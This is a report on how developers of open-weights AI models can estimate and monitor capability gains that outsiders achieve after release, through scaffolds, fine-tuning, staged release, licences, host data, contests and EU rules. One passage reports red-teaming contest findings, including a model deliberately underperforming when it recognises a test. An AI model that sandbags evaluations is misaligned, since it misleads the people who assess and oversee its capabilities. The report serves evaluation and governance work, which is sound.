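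There are good reasons not to add these gains to a lab's best score. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were not highly confident in any single estimate. For one maths fine-tune, their formula gave a gain of 1,700, which they considered implausible. The gains are also mostly confined to particular tasks and don't simply add up. In one case they describe, DeepMind's AlphaCode team applied six improvements in turn to a one-billion-parameter coding model. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and moved to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%, with two of the six improvements producing nearly all of the gain. Most importantly, the review compared improved models with plain ones. A lab that has already used tools, step-by-step reasoning and a good scaffold has many of these gains in its score, so the further gains available to outsiders should be smaller.

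Later research suggests that the remainder depends on how the developer trained the model, so open-weights models may respond differently to the same scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that training a model to work as a coding agent replaces much of what an elaborate scaffold did, such as deciding what to try next and recovering from errors. Its evidence, which it presents as suggestive, comes partly from DeepSeek V4. The early versions did about as well answering in a chat as working in a plain coding environment. The final versions, which had much more agent training, did clearly better in the coding environment. If this holds generally, a chat-only test of a recent model will be badly misleading, but a developer that tests it in an ordinary coding environment can expect a more elaborate scaffold to add less.

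*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks for AI assistants. The effect of the scaffold differed between models, and at the harder level it grew with capability within Anthropic's family of models. The paper concludes that the gap between scaffolds "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". It recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is a cheap way to find out whether a score depends heavily on the first one.

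None of these works measures how far the best later result exceeds the lab's best effort before release, which is the figure needed for the fourth step. The papers on Qwen's maths scores mostly compare outsiders' results with plain prompting, and the moving boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted to leaderboard scores describes groups of models. A developer has to collect the figures from its own and other developers' past releases.

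### What developers' safety frameworks allow for

Many developers don't commit to making such an allowance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, including whether the company describes how improvements after training affect its assessments. On that criterion, seven companies scored 10% or less, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic takes widely accessible improvements into account when it judges a model's capabilities. Microsoft commits to testing models again at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and tools have advanced.

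The companies do better at describing their own elicitation methods. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, although five companies scored zero. Scores were poor again for tracking outside changes, such as the falling cost of eliciting more capability from a model, with ten of the 12 companies scoring 10% or less.

These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than its document promises. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for instance, went well beyond what most of the frameworks require. The assessment also predates the second version of Meta's framework.

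### A range for an invented model

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model called Egret. The developer sets the task as 200 unpublished hacking puzzles, the budget at $1 million and the date at two years after release. Egret solves 40% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, and 55% after the developer's best team spends two months fine-tuning it and working on scaffolds.

To set the allowance, the developer looks at 20 earlier open-weights models that had a similar amount of pre-release testing. For each one, it takes the best reproduced public result within two years and subtracts the lab's best score before release. In order, the gaps are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 22 points. The median is 6, and the developer uses the second-highest gap, 15, as the 90th percentile. If Egret is like the other 20, its gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the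 ranking, so the chance that it will exceed 15 is 2 in 21, or about 10%.

| Figure | Egret's score | How the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| As-released score | 40% | a plain prompt and one attempt |
| Floor | 55% | the lab's best effort |
| Central estimate | 61% | 55 plus the median gap of 6 |
| Cautious ceiling | 70% | 55 plus the 90th-percentile gap of 15 |

The cautious ceiling isn't a limit. One of the 20 earlier models gained 22 points, which would take Egret to 77%.

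The range can change a release decision. Suppose the developer has a rule against publishing any model that could solve 65% of the puzzles within two years. Egret passes if the developer treats its own 55% result as a ceiling. But six of the 20 earlier models gained at least ten points, so there is about a 30% chance that someone will get Egret to 65%. Whether that risk is acceptable is a policy question, but the developer should know about it.

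The developer should adjust the gaps before using them. The gap for each earlier model includes only public results, so private successes make the allowance too small. Models whose developers barely tested them have larger gaps and belong in a separate list. The gap should also be expressed as a share of the points a model has left, because a fixed number of points makes no sense near the top of a test. Fifteen points is a third of the 45 that Egret has left, but for a model that already solves 88%, a third of the remaining 12 is four points.

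Eight months after release, a security company uploads a derivative of Egret and reports a score of 63%, which the developer confirms on puzzles that the company hasn't seen. Adding the old allowance to the new score would give 69% and 78%, but this counts part of the allowance twice, because the new score already includes eight points of the expected gain. A better quick correction is to use only the earlier models that gained at least eight points. There are eight of them, with a median gain of 11.5 points, so the central estimate becomes about 66%. Two of the eight gained 15 points or more, which raises the chance of Egret reaching 70% from about 10% to 25%.

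That correction is good enough only until the retest is finished. In the retest, the developer combines the company's training data with its own scaffold and tries other ideas that have appeared since release. If the combination reaches 66%, that becomes the new floor. The developer can't withdraw the weights, but it can correct its published estimate, warn people who defend computer systems and set a more realistic allowance for its next model.

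### When to test again

A developer should write its triggers down before release, when it has no particular result to explain away. For Egret they might be these:

- A reproduced public result passes the central estimate in the first half of the two years. A score of 61% in the last month is about what the developer predicted, but the same score in the third month suggests that the estimate was too low.
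- A new training method appears, or a much stronger model that outsiders can use to write training data.
- Someone shows that the model can do something the puzzles don't cover.
- The same budget buys several times as much computing as it did at release.
- Six months have passed since the last test.

The third event is the easiest to miss because the model's score on the original test doesn't change. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer tracking only competition puzzles would see no new score, although anyone with the weights could now copy the approach.

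The triggers that developers have published mostly concern their own actions. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change in a model's training data, later training methods, design, tools or release method. Meta says it will update its report after a major incident or if it moves a model from closed to open release. Other people make most of the changes to weights that are already public, so the triggers also have to cover what they do.

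### Who can afford this

Few developers could repeat what OpenAI did, and most open-weights models pose no threat. Casper and colleagues note that tests involving fine-tuning are especially hard to run across the thousands of models on Hugging Face because they need so much computing. Testing is easier for a developer than for a website trying to check every derivative, because the developer has to test only its own base model.

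Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing tests, designed largely for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four approaches and find that, of the 37 families of open-weights models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four and most met none.

Proportionality can also be an argument for less testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) starts from the principle that regulators shouldn't impose a heavier burden than necessary. If two tests are equally informative, the developer should be allowed to run the less burdensome one. It is hard to know when two tests are equally informative, and the paper recommends that researchers publish the burden of their tests along with the results so that others can compare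 them. In OpenAI's biology work, for example, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a test with only those two changes might have given nearly the same answer for much less money, though nobody could have known that without running the full version at least once.

Tse and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the model's capability. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This seems sensible, but a developer that uses the as-released score to choose the level of testing is relying on the score most likely to be too low. Egret, for example, might fall in the lightest group with its as-released score of 40%, but not with its 55%.

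A cheap round of elicitation before that choice would avoid most of the problem. Running a second scaffold roughly doubles the cost of the original test, and the fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' study took eight processor-hours. Even more intensive methods typically cost under 1% of what it cost to train the model, according to Davidson and colleagues, so a developer that spent $20 million on training could try one of the fine-tuning methods for less than $200,000 in computing. Specialist data and staff would add to that, and for dangerous subjects they may cost more than the computing, because only experts can write the training examples and judge the answers.

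## What developers can do to see more

The easiest time for a developer to collect detailed records of how people use its model is before it publishes the weights.

### Offering the model as a service first

A developer can run a model on its own servers for a while before letting anyone download it. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it.

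| Stage | What the developer can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users send prompts through an API | how a few experts use the model | what ordinary users would try |
| Anyone can use a monitored API | requests from the general public | what further training would add |
| Users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | the training data and settings for each derivative | methods the service doesn't support, and customers who won't upload their data |
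| Anyone can download the weights | its own hosted traffic and public traces | private use |

Hosted fine-tuning gives the best evidence of how capable a model can become, because every customer's training run is an attempt to improve it. With customers' permission, the developer could run a standard test on each derivative and keep only the score. If 300 customers fine-tuned Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and the best derivative reached 54% on unpublished bugs, the developer would know before release that 41% was far too low an estimate. However, the companies with the most valuable data would probably not participate.

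Staged release requires the developer to provide servers and staff, and users have to wait for the weights. Thinking Machines points out that each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse the model, and that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders to learn something useful. The company has not yet settled what evidence should justify each move to the next stage. Inkling did not go through the full sequence, since the company opened its weights and hosted fine-tuning at the same time.

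Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better test of the idea. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tried it first in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, report that Z.ai then widened access and offered an API before releasing the weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights came out under the permissive MIT licence. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

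Z.ai had already found the most important result in its own tests. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that all the gains came from further training, and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve turning security flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, so the result is also strong evidence that a well-funded team could have got much more out of GLM-5.2.

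It is harder to tell what the two weeks with partners added, because the model card gives scores but none of the partners' findings. In October, outsiders showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn Firefox security fixes into attacks. The partners may have already known this, or finding it may have taken more time and different people.

### What a few weeks of logs can show

Suppose Heron's developer hosts it for 20 days before release and handles 50,000 requests a day, or a million in all. An ability that shows up in one request in 100,000 should appear about ten times, while one that shows up in one request in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing. If people send ten times as many requests a day for two years after release, that makes 365 million requests, and the rarer ability should appear about 36 times.

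If the developer sees no example of something in a million requests, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million. A rate of three in a million would still produce about 1,100 cases over the two years, and doubling the preview to 40 days would only halve that number.

These calculations also depend on later users resembling the early ones, but people with sensitive data or something to hide tend to avoid a monitored service. A preview is unlikely to reveal gains that depend on tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

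A preview is much better at exposing gaps in the developer's own tests. If thousands of customers use Heron to repair spreadsheets and the developer has never tested it on that task, the developer can write a test within days. The developer can also find out that customers get better answers with a different prompt, and testing with that prompt would make the as-released score more accurate.

### Licence terms

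A developer can use its licence to make derivatives easier to find. According to the licence notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 set naming and attribution requirements for models derived from it. Alibaba, by contrast, released several Qwen2.5 models under the looser Apache 2.0 licence. A naming rule is almost no burden to a hobbyist, but a company that doesn't want competitors to know what its product is built on can choose a model with looser terms.

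A derivative's model card may name the original model without giving a score. The original developer could require anyone who improves the model to report the result, but this would be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models have permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for extra conditions on use. American courts have also generally been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and never agreed to. Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it requires a human author. Finally, a developer can't enforce the requirement against a company whose derivative it doesn't know about.

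Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly licence terms get lost. They collected 2.14 million model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified just over a million links between models and their derivatives. They took 1,916 original models whose licences ban harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, and checked whether the bans still appeared on the pages of 133,812 descendants.

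The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved with every 1.31 steps away from the original. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a reader could tell from the public pages which terms applied. After one step, a reader could do so for 38% of models. The share was above half at some of the next few steps, but fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80% of models no longer have enough public evidence to tell which terms apply.

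The study measured restrictions on use, but naming and disclosure terms probably disappear at a similar rate, because uploaders also have to copy them from page to page. The real losses are probably larger, because the team could follow only derivatives whose public pages gave some sign of their parent model. The restrictions may still be legally binding after they disappear from a page, but terms that nobody repeats do little to help a developer find derivatives.

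For comparison, Xu and colleagues tracked strict licences through Python packages. On a scale where the strictest licence scores 1, the average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to step five. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, but a fine-tuned model has no such list unless its uploader writes one.

The team also simulated rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licence information. If each model inherited the strictest terms of its ancestors, the horizon would stay at seven steps unless the site enforced the rule for more than half of those models. The rule fails because many families have no ancestor with stated terms. Requiring every model to have a declared licence worked better, increasing the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

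This suggests that a site-wide rule would help developers more than stricter licences would. Hugging Face could require every uploader to name a parent model or state that there isn't one, which would take a few seconds. But the evidence comes only from a simulation, and people who want to hide a model's origin could give a false answer.

### Statistics from hosts

A developer could arrange for the companies that serve its open-weights model to share summaries of their records, which the developer lacks. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and distribution platforms as the main places where monitoring can still happen after release. Developers and hosts already make some commercial agreements, such as the one between Moonshot and Fireworks AI under which Cursor used Kimi K2.5. Nobody seems to have published what a developer learned about its model's abilities from a host's figures.

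The most useful figure hosts could report would be a measure of success, such as how often Heron's changes to a customer's code pass the customer's own tests. Token counts would show only that people use the model.

Privacy is the main objection. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and cite research on AI agents showing that the times and details of a user's activity can identify them even when the record contains no name. A host would therefore probably report only averages over many customers, which hide the best results. Suppose 50 companies use Heron through one host. Heron's changes pass 48% of the time at 49 of them, and 70% at the other, which has its own fine-tune and scaffold. The average is 48.4%, so the developer would not notice the 70% result.

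A host could instead contact any customer with an unusually good result and ask whether it would speak to the developer. This would protect privacy, but the customer would have little reason to agree without something in return, such as engineering help or early access to the next model. The host would also risk losing customers who chose it for its privacy promises.

### Usage reports from software

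Downloaded weights can't send data back to the developer, but a program that runs them could send a count of installations, the name of the model and perhaps how often the model uses tools. This would show how many people run a model much better than download counts do, but it would show very little about how well the model works for them.

Usage reporting is also easy to avoid, because users can turn it off, block the program's internet access or choose another program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that users can "trivially" disable safeguards that a developer supplies alongside a model, and the same applies to usage reporting. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked how anyone could monitor a system on a network with no outside connection, and usage reporting offers no good way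 to do this.

The people who switch reporting off will also differ from those who don't. Suppose hobbyists run 9,000 copies of Heron and companies run 1,000. If reporting stays on in 70% of the hobbyists' copies and 5% of the companies' copies, the developer will receive reports from 6,300 hobbyist copies and 50 company copies. Companies would appear to run fewer than 1% of the copies, when they run 10%. Secret reporting might produce better numbers, but only for a few weeks, until somebody noticed it. A developer that collects reports should therefore make them optional, publish exactly what they contain, and use them to follow trends among hobbyists.

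### Prize challenges

OpenAI ran the best-known contest of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weights models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it started on 5 August 2025, the day of the release, with a prize fund of $500,000. Entrants used Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to look for unreported harmful behaviours and weaknesses. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each. According to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the Munich research centre MCML, more than 5,900 people took part. The prize fund came to about $830 for each of the more than 600 submissions, not counting the judges' time.

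The published findings include several that a developer would probably not get from ordinary logs:

- One team showed that the model could mistake text from a user for its own reasoning, and confirmed this by examining the model's internal activity. Durner, a participant, calls it his favourite project.
- A team that MCML supports found general weaknesses in safety methods that rely on the model's reasoning.
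- Holistic AI, a company whose entry reached the top ten, concluded that people need to check whole systems of agents as well as the model inside them.
- Durner himself found that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to recognise a test. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he reports that the judges praised this as work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", which means doing worse on purpose when being tested.

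Durner's finding matters most for capability estimates. If a model sometimes does worse when it recognises a test, its score may be too low, and repeating the test won't correct that. Testers would have to make their tasks look more like ordinary work.

A developer could use the same format to look for gains in ability instead of flaws. Heron's developer could offer prizes for the highest score on 200 unpublished bugs, with one class for entrants who spend less than $100 and another for those who spend less than $10,000. Winners would have to hand over their derivative, scaffold and training recipe. The developer would then know the best result shown at each budget, on the same test and by the same date. If entrants couldn't read each other's work, the developer could also count how many of them found each improvement and use Chao's formula to estimate how many improvements nobody found.

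A $50,000 prize won't attract a company whose private fine-tune earns millions. Contests will mostly attract the academics and hobbyists who already publish, but developers will get their results sooner and in a form that is easier to compare.

Public contests are also a poor way to look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which covered a closed model, offered $25,000 for the first method that fully defeated the biology safeguards, but only approved applicants could take part, and they had to keep their findings secret. A developer of an open-weights model could run a similar program, but it couldn't repair the copies people already have. It would have to warn the people who could defend against the danger, so complete secrecy would make less sense.

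### Grants, reporting channels and conversations

Research grants can pay for slower work than a contest, which lasts a few weeks. Thinking Machines says it will soon launch grants for safety research that uses Tinker. Because this research would run on the company's servers, the company could learn of results before they were published, if the grant terms allowed it. It is too early to tell whether these grants work.

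Grants can also buy information about failed attempts, which is otherwise almost impossible to get. A developer could give ten groups $20,000 each to improve Heron at reading chemical diagrams, and require them all to report their final scores. If nine groups gained nothing and one gained four points, the developer would have decent evidence that a small team can't do much better with current methods. Without the grants, it would probably see only a paper reporting the four-point gain.

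Reporting channels cost much less, but people need to know which one to use. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing AI incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants felt that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. Someone who finds that a model is surprisingly good at something harmless has even less idea where to report it, since nothing has gone wrong. A short form could ask for the exact model version, the prompt, the scaffold, the score and the original model's score on the same test, and should accept anonymous reports.

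A developer can also offer people something useful in return for reliable results. Axios reports that Z.ai started a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. If they tell Z.ai which bugs were real, it will learn how well the model works on code it has never tested. Z.ai also publishes a list of flaws its models have found, which according to eWeek covered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects when GLM-5.3 came out. The list is good evidence that the models can find real flaws, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of false alarms.

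Question sessions with users take the least effort, only a few hours of staff time. Staff could answer questions on a forum like r/LocalLLaMA and ask members what has surprised them about the model. They can also meet users in person. For example, ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools, held a hackathon on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models for 75 people from companies, universities and charities. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave one of the opening speeches. Teams compared different versions of their content policies, connected the models to their existing software and looked for the models' limits. Staff at an event like this can see where people struggle with a model, which they would rarely learn from a forum post. A handful of enthusiastic users may not be typical, so the developer should treat what they say as ideas for tests.

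### What rules and standards ask for

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, imposes no duties. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and has good effects on society. The first category, functionality, is the closest to this subject because it includes measuring a system's capabilities, but it mainly covers whether the system still works as intended. A developer could follow that advice closely and still miss that outsiders had made its model much more capable. The report also leaves out the adoption and spread of models, which are among the few things an open-weights developer can observe.

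The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so most open-weights developers are outside it. The chapter would not normally cover Heron, which took 10²⁴ operations to train.

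Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with monitoring after release. Companies that sign the Code have to "gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". They must also monitor the model within any AI systems they provide themselves, and "take into account" a list of 11 example methods. A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing could use most of them:

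| Methods listed in Measure 3.5 | Can a developer that hosts nothing use them? |
|---|---|
| user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms | yes, but it will hear only from people who come forward |
| bug bounties, community evaluations and leaderboards | yes |
| regular talks with affected people | yes |
| watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | yes, for whatever is public |
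| supporting outside research | yes, and more easily than a closed developer, because researchers can already get the weights |
| privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs | no, unless hosts share their records |
| collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | only for breaches that somebody reports |
| monitoring hidden reasoning | doesn't apply, since anyone running the model can read its reasoning |

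The last row reflects the only difference for open models in the Code's list of methods, which gives hidden reasoning as an example only for "models for which the parameters are not publicly available for download". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weights models, says the Code encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings instead of monitoring. That goes further than the text of Measure 3.5, which has no exemption for open models. An open-weights developer that signs the Code still has to monitor with the methods available to it.

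Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model. Under the Code, publishing the weights is one way to do this. But unless the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that made a version without refusals for its worst-case tests would therefore have to share that version as well as the ordinary weights. Evaluators may publish what they find, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

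The Code also lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safety measure, so a staged release like GLM-5.3's fits well with it. If the risks later become unacceptable, signatories must take steps that can include withdrawing or recalling the model, a duty that an open-weights developer cannot fully meet. The developer can publish a safer replacement and remove the files from its own page, which the UK AI Security Institute notes can still slow their spread, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
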